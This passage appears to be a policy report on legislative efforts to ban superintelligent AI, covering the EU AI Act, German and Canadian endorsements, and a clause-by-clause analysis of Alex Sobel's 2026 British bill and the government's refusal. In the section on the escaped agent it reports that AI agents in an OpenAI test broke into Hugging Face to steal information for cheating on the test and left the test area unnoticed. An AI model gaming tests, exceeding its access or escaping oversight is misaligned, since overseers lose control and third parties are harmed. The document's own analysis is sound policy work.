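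By 2024 the EU had adopted roughly the binding regulation that British signatories were still asking for, so a German MP who signed a translation of the British statement would have been demanding something that already existed. That may be why ControlAI used the Canadian text instead, although it could equally have chosen that text because it was the most recent one available.

### Why the Act is not a prohibition

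The Act does not limit how capable a model can be. A company can train a model with a thousand times the threshold amount of computing if it carries out the required tests and deals with the risks it finds. The Commission could in principle order the withdrawal of a dangerous model, but only that one model, and only after an assessment. The campaigners want states to ban superintelligence as a category before anyone builds it.

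Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright, including the use of manipulative systems and the scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. The AfD suggested in its questions that AI which modifies itself without control might fall under these bans. That is doubtful, because none of the banned practices is defined by how autonomous or capable a system is.

The Act has a second limit that matters more for superintelligence. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which the Bundesregierung quotes in full, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototypes before putting them on the market. A company that intends to release a model in Europe must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which can be well before training ends. But a company that built a system in California for its own use and never offered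 it to Europeans could stay outside the rules. Sobel's shutdown amendment in Britain had a similar gap.

If Germany tried to close the gap by itself with a law against certain models, the law would be open to legal challenge, because the Act is meant to give the whole EU one set of rules. The most likely way around this is to justify the law on national security grounds, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the Act does not apply to it. ControlAI's statement describes superintelligence as a national security matter. A German ban on that basis would still not bind developers abroad.

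The debate over simplifying the Act has mostly concerned other parts of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, but keeping the duties for models with systemic risk. The delay would hardly affect a company trying to build superintelligence, though it would matter a good deal to employers and banks.

The political mood in Germany makes new restrictions harder to pass. On 20 March 2026 the Bundestag debated the bill that puts the AI Act into effect in Germany, and Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, argued for it largely on grounds of competitiveness. He described a young founder from Munich whose AI made factories up to 20% more efficient. He said her first customer was American because the legal framework there was faster and easier to deal with (Wildberger 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers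 für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*). Mieves also spoke in the debate, according to the Bundestag's record. The bill was due for a vote on 11 June (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*).

### The Greens' motion of October 2026

German politicians paid much more attention to dangerous AI in the second half of 2026. In June the government founded an AI safety institute to assess the risks of AI, examine the country's laws for a crisis and exchange information with other states, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In September Germany joined Canada and 18 other countries in the United Nations statement that raised the possibility of an international institution for AI.

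Three days after that statement, on 25 September, the Bundestag held a topical debate on AI regulation at the request of the opposition Greens. Speakers from several parties thanked them for it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, reports that members of different parties asked for safer AI and for more German and European self-reliance in the technology. These aims can conflict, because a country trying to catch up with American developers has a reason to resist limits on how powerful models may become.

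The Greens then prepared their own proposal. In early October they announced an online discussion titled "AI out of control?", with Rebecca Lenhard, their digital spokeswoman in the Bundestag, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament. In the invitation, Notz (2026), *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“*, they warned equally against basing policy on the companies' sales promises and basing it on dramatic risk scenarios alone. They asked which dangers science could reliably identify and which safeguards were really necessary. They started more cautiously than ControlAI, whose briefings open with the warning about extinction.

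On 29 October the party's parliamentary group called for stricter safety rules for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI. It wanted the government to strengthen public oversight and press for binding safety requirements, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). This makes the motion as strong as the British pledge. The Bundestag's summary mentions no prohibition. A 30-minute first debate was scheduled for 13 November, according to Hausding's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

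The motion comes from the whole Green group, which won 85 seats in the 2025 election, so it commits the party to defending its contents in the chamber and in committee. In that respect it is stronger support than ControlAI had gathered anywhere except through the Bloc Québécois. But the Greens are in opposition, and the governing parties, which have a majority, seldom vote for opposition motions. Even if the Bundestag adopted it, the motion would be a request to the government and would not change the law.

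In October the AfD asked further questions, this time about what exactly the new institute would do (the Bundestag's *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026)). It submitted another set after reports that Anthropic's model Mythos could quickly find security flaws in existing software (the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026)). These questions concern the capabilities of actual models and the work of an existing agency, not a treaty on superintelligence.

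The Greens' motion should not be read as a step towards a ban either. At their conference in Berlin in early December, the party warned about the electricity that data centres use but did not want to slow AI development in Europe, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026). The headline was that the state should become a major customer for AI. A party can consistently hold this position and still oppose superintelligence, but it would have to decide at what point to restrict development, and the Greens' published demands leave that open.

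### The European Parliament and the two calls of 2025

Twelve members of the European Parliament took a joint position on the most powerful AI models before ControlAI had briefed anyone. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months. Weeks later, the twelve MEPs, who were working on the AI Act, replied with their own letter. They shared some of the institute's concerns but found parts of its letter alarmist. They urged the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a summit on "very powerful" AI and promised rules designed for such models within the Act, but they did not ask for a pause.

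These twelve were already negotiating a law, an advantage that few of ControlAI's signatories have had. The final Act included duties on general-purpose models, but the letter should not be credited with them because it mainly announced work that its signatories were doing anyway. The letter was about regulating powerful AI and did not mention forbidding superintelligence.

Two international calls in the autumn of 2025 went further. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September during the United Nations General Assembly, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with effective enforcement. It left governments to choose the limits, so someone could sign it with superintelligence in mind or to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

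The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit reported on it in *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. They included Pascale St-Onge, a former Canadian heritage minister, as well as Hinton, Bengio, the right-wing American commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

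The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This closes a loophole in ControlAI's Canadian definition, because it covers controllable systems too, and their makers would have to wait until scientists agreed that the systems were controllable. Nobody has made the two conditions for lifting the ban precise. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, who would measure public support, or whether national laws or a treaty should impose the ban in the meantime.

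Bengio's comment beside his signature, quoted by BetaKit, shows that a supporter can regard the ban as temporary. He wrote that learning to design AI that is incapable of harming people is necessary "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Others signed expecting that the conditions will never be met, which is also a fair reading.

In January 2026 PauseAI's German branch entered a demand in the Bundestag's lobbying register for a ban under international law on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if the same two conditions are met. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026) proposes that training runs require approval from an international agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. This plan is much more developed than the October statement, but it comes from a campaign group,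 and the register entry is not evidence that any member of the Bundestag agrees with it.

People from any profession could sign the two 2025 calls, so their totals cannot be compared with ControlAI's lists of legislators. Establishing how many sitting members of the European Parliament or national parliaments signed would require checking the names one by one. The table below omits France, Italy, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and the international associations of parliamentarians because their record has not been established. Their omission is not evidence that legislators there oppose limits or that none has endorsed them.

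### Endorsements by country

The British total is lgonza's count for 5 May 2026, and the Canadian total is from the launch on 3 June. The Greens' motion is included for comparison, although its supporters did not sign a campaign text.

| Legislature | Text | Strength of demand | Names | Parties | Resulting proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, including devolved legislatures | ControlAI's British statement | Binding regulation | 125 | Nine, plus bishops, crossbench and unaffiliated peers | Shutdown amendment, then a separate bill for a prohibition |
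| Canada | ControlAI's Canadian statement | International prohibition | 33, of whom 21 through one party's signature | Bloc Québécois, Conservatives, Liberals, independents and non-party senators | No bill or motion known |
| Germany | ControlAI's German page | International prohibition, in a draft that still named Canada | 1 in April 2026 | Social Democrats | None known |
| Germany | Green motion of October 2026 | Binding regulation | Parliamentary group that won 85 seats | Greens | The motion itself |
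| European Parliament | Open letter of April 2023 | A summit, and rules for very powerful AI | 12 | Several political groups | Duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act, already under negotiation |

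## September 2026: the British bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He had announced it that summer, when Britain got a new prime minister and an AI agent escaped from a test at OpenAI. The bill would make building superintelligence a crime, which goes much further than the campaign statement Sobel had signed.

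### An escaped agent and a new cabinet

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to steal information that would help them cheat on OpenAI's test, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. OpenAI reportedly took a week to realise that the agent had left the test area, and by then somebody had told the FBI, according to Ahmed. Another technology firm, Modal, knew that the same agent had tried to compromise users of its platforms.

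The incident supports part of Sobel's case, because a leading developer lost track of a system that was committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. But the agent was trying to do well on a test, and the company it attacked stopped it. The incident is therefore a better argument for inspections and emergency powers than for banning superintelligence, which nobody has built.

Sobel's March shutdown amendment would not have covered OpenAI's agent, which was still in testing. He encouraged the Lords to take up the amendment anyway, and was pleased that American legislators were considering similar powers. But he thought a kill switch would be of limited use against a system more capable than the engineers and security services trying to stop it.

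By the end of July, Andy Burnham was prime minister and had appointed Kanishka Narayan as an AI minister who would attend cabinet. Narayan had answered the Commons debate on AI safety in December without mentioning superintelligence. Luciana Berger told Ahmed that the appointment showed the new prime minister had made AI a priority. However, it did not commit Burnham to any particular law.

Sobel also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer at the AI Security Institute. Irving thought the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet, and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan". Sobel wrote that his bill "gives legs to this plan". Irving's view is valuable because he worked inside the body ministers rely on for advice about AI, though his support for the aim does not amount to an endorsement of a criminal law passed by one country.

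### Sobel's speech

UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists "Artificial superintelligence" as the ten minute rule motion for 8 September. The motion came after Treasury questions, an urgent question on the Falkland Islands and ministerial statements on the Middle East and online safety, and before the Health Bill.

Sobel said that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He praised AI in general as the crucial technology of the century but called superintelligent AI "an entity in its own right", not a tool. He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that would answer to nobody and could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes these passages.

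"Colleagues, we need to take back control," he said, borrowing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He argued that Britain could not be truly sovereign if it allowed anyone to develop a threat like superintelligence. The appeal to sovereignty may persuade MPs who dislike regulation, and it suits a law that applies only in Britain. But it does not address the harder problem of development abroad, because a superintelligence in California would threaten British sovereignty as much as one in London.

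Five days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced an American counterpart, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders's office.

### Two titles and one available text

ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. It published the text on 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported. Versions had circulated for months, and ControlAI was already offering the bill to legislators in the spring.

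ControlAI calls its draft the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Parliament's website lists bill number 4288 as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The two are clearly meant to be the same bill, because the official description of the listed bill's purpose, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", matches the opening of ControlAI's draft except for a comma.

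It is unclear whether Parliament has printed a full text. An MP can introduce a ten minute rule bill before finishing it, and some such bills never appear in print. For example, UK Parliament's page *Freight Crime Bill* lists no papers for a bill introduced in the same way in the previous session. Sobel could therefore still change ControlAI's draft before MPs had an official text to debate. The wording may already have changed slightly, since Pinsent Masons quotes a definition of superintelligence with "capability" where an earlier copy of the draft has "capabilities". The account below follows that earlier copy.

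### A definition based on defeating the state

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities in their work: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention the system's intelligence, and a system that outperformed every scientist would fall outside it unless it could also threaten the state.

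In March ControlAI had promoted a different definition, in which superintelligent AI could "escape human oversight". The bill's definition is better in one respect, because it depends on whether a system could defeat the authorities, regardless of who gives the orders. The bill would therefore ban a company's system that could overpower the police and the army, even if it obeyed its owners perfectly and so had not escaped oversight.

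The definition doesn't make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one, or for how long. The draft counts any system as AI if it adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, so a self-spreading program that adapted to defences and could disable police communications for a weekend might qualify as superintelligence. Most people would call such a program dangerous malware instead.

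Lord Tarassenko preferred a performance-based definition from Google DeepMind, which he described to the House of Lords in January (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). It has five levels, from AI that matches an unskilled person to AI that outperforms all human beings, and it separates systems built for one task from general ones. Researchers could track a system's level by testing it against people. But a law against the top level would have to exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which Tarassenko said had already reached it. ControlAI's definition needs no such exemption, because AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures would not enable it to defeat the police.

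A company about to train a system cannot tell from either definition whether it will count as superintelligence, and nobody could safely test whether a finished system can defeat the British state. The draft therefore relies heavily on precursors, which inspectors can observe earlier.

### Precursors: chips, skills and automated research

The draft divides precursors into three kinds and treats each differently.

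| Kind | Meaning | Named in the draft | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to building superintelligence | Computing power for AI | Suppliers keep records and report to the government |
| Skill | An ability that suggests a system is close to superintelligence | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against improving it |
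| Accelerant | A research goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build | Automated AI research | Banned |

The rules on resources are the mildest. The Home Secretary would designate the largest suppliers of AI computing power, such as data centre companies, and publish a list of them. Each would have to record its customers, how much computing power they received and, where known, what they wanted it for. These records would help identify customers with enough computing power to warrant closer scrutiny. Any supplier, large or small, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The bill sets no limit on how much computing power a company may buy.

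A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with people playing no meaningful part in the important steps. An agent that could break into a network by itself would have the hacking skill, but a chatbot that explains a hacking technique to a criminal would not. The agent would still qualify with an employee in charge of it, because the test is what the system could do without one.

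The Home Secretary would have to make regulations on how developers must avoid significant improvements in these skills. Developers would have to filter hacking manuals and similar material out of their training data, for example, and make sure that training did not reward a model for deceiving people. They would also have to manage abilities that are harmless in themselves but likely to improve a listed skill. This last duty could be the most expensive, because a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at hacking too, and programming is one of the main things companies want from AI.

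Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which dangers they addressed, how each precaution would reduce those dangers, and why the rules restricted no more than necessary. The Home Secretary would then review this assessment at least every six months. This is a sensible way to regulate a fast-changing technology, and it would require the government to publish reasoning that critics could challenge.

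The draft puts the Home Secretary in charge of carrying out the bill, although the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for AI policy. The choice fits a campaign that presents superintelligence as a security threat. It would also move enforcement away from the department with the closest contacts with AI companies, but the Home Office would have to find its own experts or borrow them from the AI Security Institute.

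### Intentional and reckless development

The draft makes it an offence to deliberately try to build superintelligence or to help others build it. It is no defence that the work would have brought benefits, that the company followed a voluntary safety code, or that the activity was a sideline to other research. Deliberately deploying or operating a superintelligent system is a separate offence.

The law would also apply to people who never wanted to build superintelligence but were reckless about the risk. A prosecutor would first have to show a substantial risk that their work could produce superintelligence or help to produce it. The court would presume such a risk if the work had significantly improved one of the listed skills. The prosecutor would then have to show that the developers ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would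 have stopped.

Breaking the rules on precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness. Extra precautions would count in a developer's favour only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence. A laboratory could not defend itself by citing its research on controlling a superintelligent system.

Anyone who took part in activities that contributed to a company's offence would also count as having committed it. To avoid conviction, an employee would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid doing so. An engineer who suspected what was happening and objected, but stayed in the job, might fail the second condition. The draft also requires protections for whistleblowers and provides for lenient treatment of people who report accidents.

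### What a conviction would cost

Under the bill, a company that deliberately tries to build a superintelligent system in Britain would face a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion.

If the company carries on, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The company takes in about £54.8 million a day, so each further day would cost it up to £2.7 million. A year of maximum daily fines would add about £1 billion, only half the original fine.

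A separate clause treats a continuing offence as a new offence each day. Read literally, it might allow a fine of up to £2 billion a day, but the drafters probably didn't intend this, since they also included a daily fine of £2.7 million.

The formula is much weaker against a young company. The maximum fine is £18 million for any firm with a turnover below £180 million. A new laboratory with billions of pounds from investors but no revenue would face at most that amount and no daily fine, because the daily fine is 5% of turnover.

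Individuals could also go to prison for life, and judges would have to consider at sentencing whether the offender was a senior decision-maker. The court would have to confiscate the models, data, software and computing equipment used in the crime, then order their destruction unless investigators needed them as evidence. For a company whose main asset is a trained model, losing it could be worse than the fine.

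| Offence or failure | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Life imprisonment | £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines |
| Automating AI research | Life imprisonment | The same |
| Neglecting the precautions on skills | A fine that the Home Secretary sets by regulation | The same |
| Hiding information, obstructing an inspector or defying a notice or direction | Two years in prison, a fine or both | A fine |
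| Failing to keep or supply records of computing power | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure | The same |

The second row is the most surprising, because an engineer who automated AI research would face the same maximum sentence as someone who built a superintelligence and switched it on. This makes sense only if one believes that automated research could lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to intervene. ControlAI holds that view, but the British campaign statement did not ask legislators to share it.

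### Inspections, notices and emergency directions

The bill would let the Home Secretary send inspectors into business premises to examine equipment and records and to test AI systems. Inspectors could run these tests without the company watching and forbid it to keep the results. This would prevent a developer from training its model to pass the government's tests without making it any safer.

The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop a particular activity if the company appeared to be breaking the law, or likely to break it, and its work risked contributing to superintelligence. A preservation notice would forbid the company to delete relevant data.

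The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction, without any suspicion of a crime, when a listed skill in an AI system had reached, or was approaching, a level that put national security at risk. The developer might have to stop training, restrict the system's use or switch off its computers. A direction could last up to six months, and renewing it would require a new review and an explanation to Parliament. This power would fill the two largest gaps in Sobel's March amendment, because the Home Secretary could act before an attack and against a system that was still in the laboratory.

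Suspension notices have fewer safeguards. The draft sets no maximum length for them and does not require the Home Secretary to report them to Parliament. It provides no special appeal against either power, so a company would have to seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully but usually not whether the minister was right. Speed matters more than a hearing in a real emergency, but a company whose main project was stopped for two years would deserve better protection than the draft offers.

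### The duty to seek a treaty

Part 5 of the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence and controlling its precursors. The agreement should provide for inspection and enforcement, and allow its members to put pressure on countries that stay out.

No court could make a minister succeed in such negotiations, and it would be difficult to prove that a minister had not tried hard enough. The bill therefore adds duties that are easier to check. Britain would have to host or co-host an international meeting of ministers in each half of the year. The Home Secretary would have to report on progress every year and set out the government's negotiating aims in the first report. A government that disliked the policy could meet all these requirements without achieving anything, although it would have to do so publicly.

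The bill would also require the Home Secretary to prepare, within six months of its passing, a plan for the possibility that somebody, in Britain or abroad, had built a superintelligent system or was about to. The plan would cover the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police, and officials would rehearse it every six months. Even opponents of the ban could find the plan useful, since a foreign system could cause an emergency whether or not Britain had outlawed its own.

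### A London laboratory under the draft

Many companies with no interest in superintelligence could break this law. A London laboratory might sell an AI agent that breaks into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Under the draft, deliberately producing a significant improvement in a listed skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, so engineers who improved the agent's hacking in this way would commit the intentional offence. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and the benefit to clients would be no defence.

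Suppose instead that the laboratory trains a model to write better software, and the model also becomes much better at hacking. The engineers did not set out to improve that skill, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness. The court would presume a substantial risk because the skill had improved. The laboratory would probably avoid conviction if it had followed the rules on precautions and watched for the improvement, but probably not if it had ignored the rules. This seems reasonable, although following the rules does not guarantee immunity.

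Including the skill of acquiring money has even stranger results. An AI system has this skill if it can independently control financial assets or earn revenue sufficient to buy services or equipment. That definition could cover a City of London trading firm that deliberately made its automated trading program more profitable. ControlAI was presumably thinking of an escaped system that could pay for its own computers. The Home Secretary might be able to write narrower regulations, but Parliament would be taking a risk by creating a crime with a life sentence and hoping that a minister would later make it reasonable.

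Companies would also struggle to know when an improvement was large enough to matter. The draft's test is whether an expert would see "a meaningful increase" in the system's ability. That definition formally applies only to the section on precautions, and the sections on the most serious crimes use almost the same term without defining it.

AI-written code would often be legal under the bill. An engineer could ask an AI system to write a program for training another model, as long as she had approved the design and method in advance. The ban on automated research covers AI that makes or significantly influences such choices without a person approving each important stage. She would probably be breaking the law if she left a group of agents to decide overnight which experiments to run and how to change the training method.

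This limit is clearer than the one for skills, because a company can keep records of who approved what. But a busy engineer could approve hundreds of decisions she barely understood and still technically comply. The ban also covers AI that designs specialised chips with the same autonomy, so it could affect chip designers that do no AI research.

The draft binds the Crown, so the government would also have to obey it, and it contains no exception for the intelligence services. An agency that built a better autonomous hacking tool would be breaking the same rule as the London laboratory. This is consistent with the view that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, but it would also give the security services a strong reason to oppose the bill.

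### What the bill would leave alone abroad

The offences apply only to activities in Britain, but an activity counts if a substantial part of its technical, computing, operational or organisational steps takes place there. A laboratory could not avoid the law by renting computers in Texas if its researchers designed the system in London. The law would also cover an American executive who directed work in London.

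If a company moved its whole superintelligence project from Britain to Texas, the bill would not apply to the project. The bill also would not stop American or Chinese companies from building superintelligence in their own countries, and it would do little about British customers using a foreign system over the internet. Most of the world's leading AI companies would only have to change their work in Britain. Google DeepMind would be affected much more because its headquarters are in London.

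Berger, who wants more investment in British AI, complained to Ahmed that the country was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". Sobel's bill could make that reliance harder to reduce. A British company trying to catch up would have to limit its model's hacking skills and avoid automating its research, while its foreign competitors did neither. It might still build excellent AI for hospitals or banks, but investors would have a reason to put their money elsewhere.

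Supporters can reply that Britain needs to accept limits itself before it asks others to do so, and that a British law would save other countries time when drafting their own. ControlAI presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an agreement, so the ban's small effect alone is a weak objection to its plan, though the objection becomes stronger if no other country follows.

### Mistakes in the drafting

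The draft contains at least five faulty cross-references, most of them probably left over from earlier versions in which the clauses had different numbers. Some would matter if the text became law unchanged:

- The fine for neglecting precautions applies to an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection tells the Home Secretary to review an assessment. The offence is in section 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty.
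- The test for whether an AI system has too much autonomy in research refers to itself when it should refer to the definition of automated research.
- Parliament is supposed to approve any additions to the list of banned research goals in advance. The clause requiring this also refers to itself, which might leave a weaker procedure in place, under which new regulations stand unless Parliament objects.
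- The penalty for automated research cites section 14(1), though section 14 has no subsections.
- The clause on emergency plans looks for the meaning of "reporting period" in section 36. It is in section 35.

A judge could probably work out what the drafters intended in each case, but courts are more cautious about repairing mistakes in criminal laws because people are entitled to know what is forbidden.

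The protection for whistleblowers has a more serious fault, which is that it covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, which deals with enforcement. The crimes of building superintelligence and automating research are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer who reported her employer might therefore be immune from a charge of obstructing an inspector but not from a charge that carries a life sentence.

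The law would come into force three months after royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act, but the Home Secretary would have six months from royal assent to create the schemes for whistleblowers and for people who report their own accidents. The new crimes could therefore apply for up to three months before those protections exist.

The ban on automated research takes effect only once the Home Secretary has made regulations naming automated research as an accelerant. The draft requires those regulations, and regulations on the four skills, but sets no deadline for either. A reluctant minister could therefore delay the most practical parts of the law for a long time.

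A parliamentary committee could quickly correct all of these faults if the bill reached that stage. Narrowing the broad definitions of skills would take longer, because supporters would have to decide how much ordinary AI development they were willing to stop.

### Supporters and sceptics

Before Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill, the actor and broadcaster Stephen Fry had called on MPs to do so. In an endorsement published by ControlAI, he wrote that superintelligence could threaten humanity at least as much as nuclear power, and that the bill "would allow Britain to lead the way in keeping this technology safe". The historian Yuval Noah Harari has endorsed the wider campaign, but Ahmed described him as wanting an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration. Such an agency can approve products that pass its tests, whereas Sobel's bill would never allow an agency to approve superintelligence.

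Some allies may want a more temporary ban than the draft proposes. Irving advised against building superintelligence "yet", and Lord Goldsmith had asked for a prohibition until people knew how to contain it. The draft has no procedure for lifting the ban if scientists solve that problem. Parliament could repeal the law at any time, but nothing in the bill encourages work on safe superintelligence.

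Sobel wanted ordinary AI regulation as well as the ban. He chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers that called on 14 September for a separate and much broader AI law. He wanted a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, and he wanted people to know when AI was being used in decisions that affected them, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). He also said that regulation should be proportionate and aimed at the greatest risks. The trading firm and the network testers could reasonably object that his own bill does not meet that standard.

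Existing law deals with some harm from AI. Pinsent Masons reports that a taskforce on English private law examined how employers, professionals and manufacturers could be liable for harm they did not intend. Laura Gallagher, a lawyer at the firm, expected that companies would be unable to avoid responsibility by blaming the technology. Claims for compensation may make companies more careful with faulty products, but they come after the damage. They would be useless against a system that had already overpowered the courts, which is the danger Sobel wants to prevent.

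Most of the early legal commentary concerned the bill's chances of passing. Pinsent Masons noted how rarely private members' bills become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, also thought it unlikely to pass but saw it as a sign of pressure for a dedicated AI law. Sobel had conceded in the summer that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but he expected it to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". On the day he introduced it, the government told reporters that a ban was not the "right approach".

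## July to December 2026: the letter to the prime minister, the government's refusal and the policy that followed

On 16 July 2026 a peer asked when Britain would have AI regulation, and the government answered mainly by talking about economic growth and the AI Security Institute. More than 70 MPs and peers later asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, although the government had already turned the bill down. By the end of November, Burnham was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

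### "We will legislate where we need to"

The peer who raised the subject in July thought the institute's research was important but pointed out that it had no power to make companies cooperate. He accused the government of a "wait and see" attitude. "AI also sees, but it does not wait," he said, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

The minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to", as it had with the Online Safety Act, and that rules should be specific to each use of AI. Another peer said that Australia was about to adopt mandatory standards for AI and that nine in ten British people wanted the same. In reply, she cited investment in infrastructure, "AI growth zones" and training for 10 million workers. When a third peer asked whether the new prime minister knew about and supported this approach, she answered only the other parts of his question.

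Nobody in the exchange mentioned superintelligence. The minister said that the institute would advise the government on the risks, and that the government would act if it found a gap in the law. This gave the institute considerable influence, because ministers would find it hard to keep waiting if its experts reported that a serious danger was close.

The government's first response to that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, was a new "agentic AI incident response capability". Computer Weekly compared it to first responders for cyberattacks. Such a team could limit the damage from an escaped agent, but it would place no duties on the company that built the agent.

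### The letter of 11 September

Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, its supporters wrote to Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell signed, as did Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, who sits in the Lords. The signatories came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

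The 70 signatories were about 5% of the members of the two Houses, fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed ControlAI's campaign statement by May. But the letter is much better evidence of support for a ban, because its signatories asked the prime minister to back a specific bill that would make building superintelligence a crime, whereas those who signed the statement had asked only for binding regulation. Some may still have disagreed with parts of the bill, such as its penalties.

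The signatories had good reason to write to Burnham instead of trying to recruit more backbenchers, because ministers could give the bill time for debate or copy its main provisions into a government bill.

The second request was for an international agreement. In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The signatories wanted Burnham to use the position to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat.

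These two routes to a treaty are hard to combine. The G20 normally decides by consensus, so one large member can block or weaken an agreement, while a coalition of the willing goes ahead without the countries that refuse. Donald Trump is hostile to global control of AI, so a G20 agreement that included the United States would probably be weak, but a coalition without it could not restrict most of the leading companies. The G20 presidency could still help a coalition to form, since the host sets the agenda and meets every other member government during the year.

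### Why the government refused

The government had rejected the bill before the letter arrived. On 8 September, the day of Sobel's speech, it said a ban was not the "right approach", but according to Figueiredo it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. It did not change its position on the bill after the letter.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a fuller explanation at the Labour Party conference that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres needed to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

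The first reason depends on a shortage of infrastructure that the government was trying to fix. In July it had been promoting its growth zones for data centres. If the zones succeed, the obstacle Narayan relied on will shrink, and no law will replace it. The shortage also doesn't stop researchers in London from designing a system and training it on computers abroad, which Sobel's bill would cover.

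The copyright argument rests on the fact that training a language model involves copying enormous amounts of text. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. Licensing enough material is difficult and expensive, but a rich company could do it. A developer that copies without permission is probably not committing a crime. It risks a civil lawsuit from the material's owners, which it can treat as a cost of doing business.

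English courts have barely tested the question. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing said the closest case was a lawsuit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which develops an image generator. Getty originally claimed that Stability had unlawfully copied its pictures for training. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain, and it dropped that claim.

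Even if Narayan were right about the law, copyright would be a strange way to prevent superintelligence, because it depends on who owns the training data, not on what the system can do. It could prohibit a small chatbot trained on pirated novels but allow a system capable of defeating the army if the developer had paid for the data. A change in copyright policy to please AI companies would also remove the supposed ban, perhaps without anyone in Parliament discussing superintelligence.

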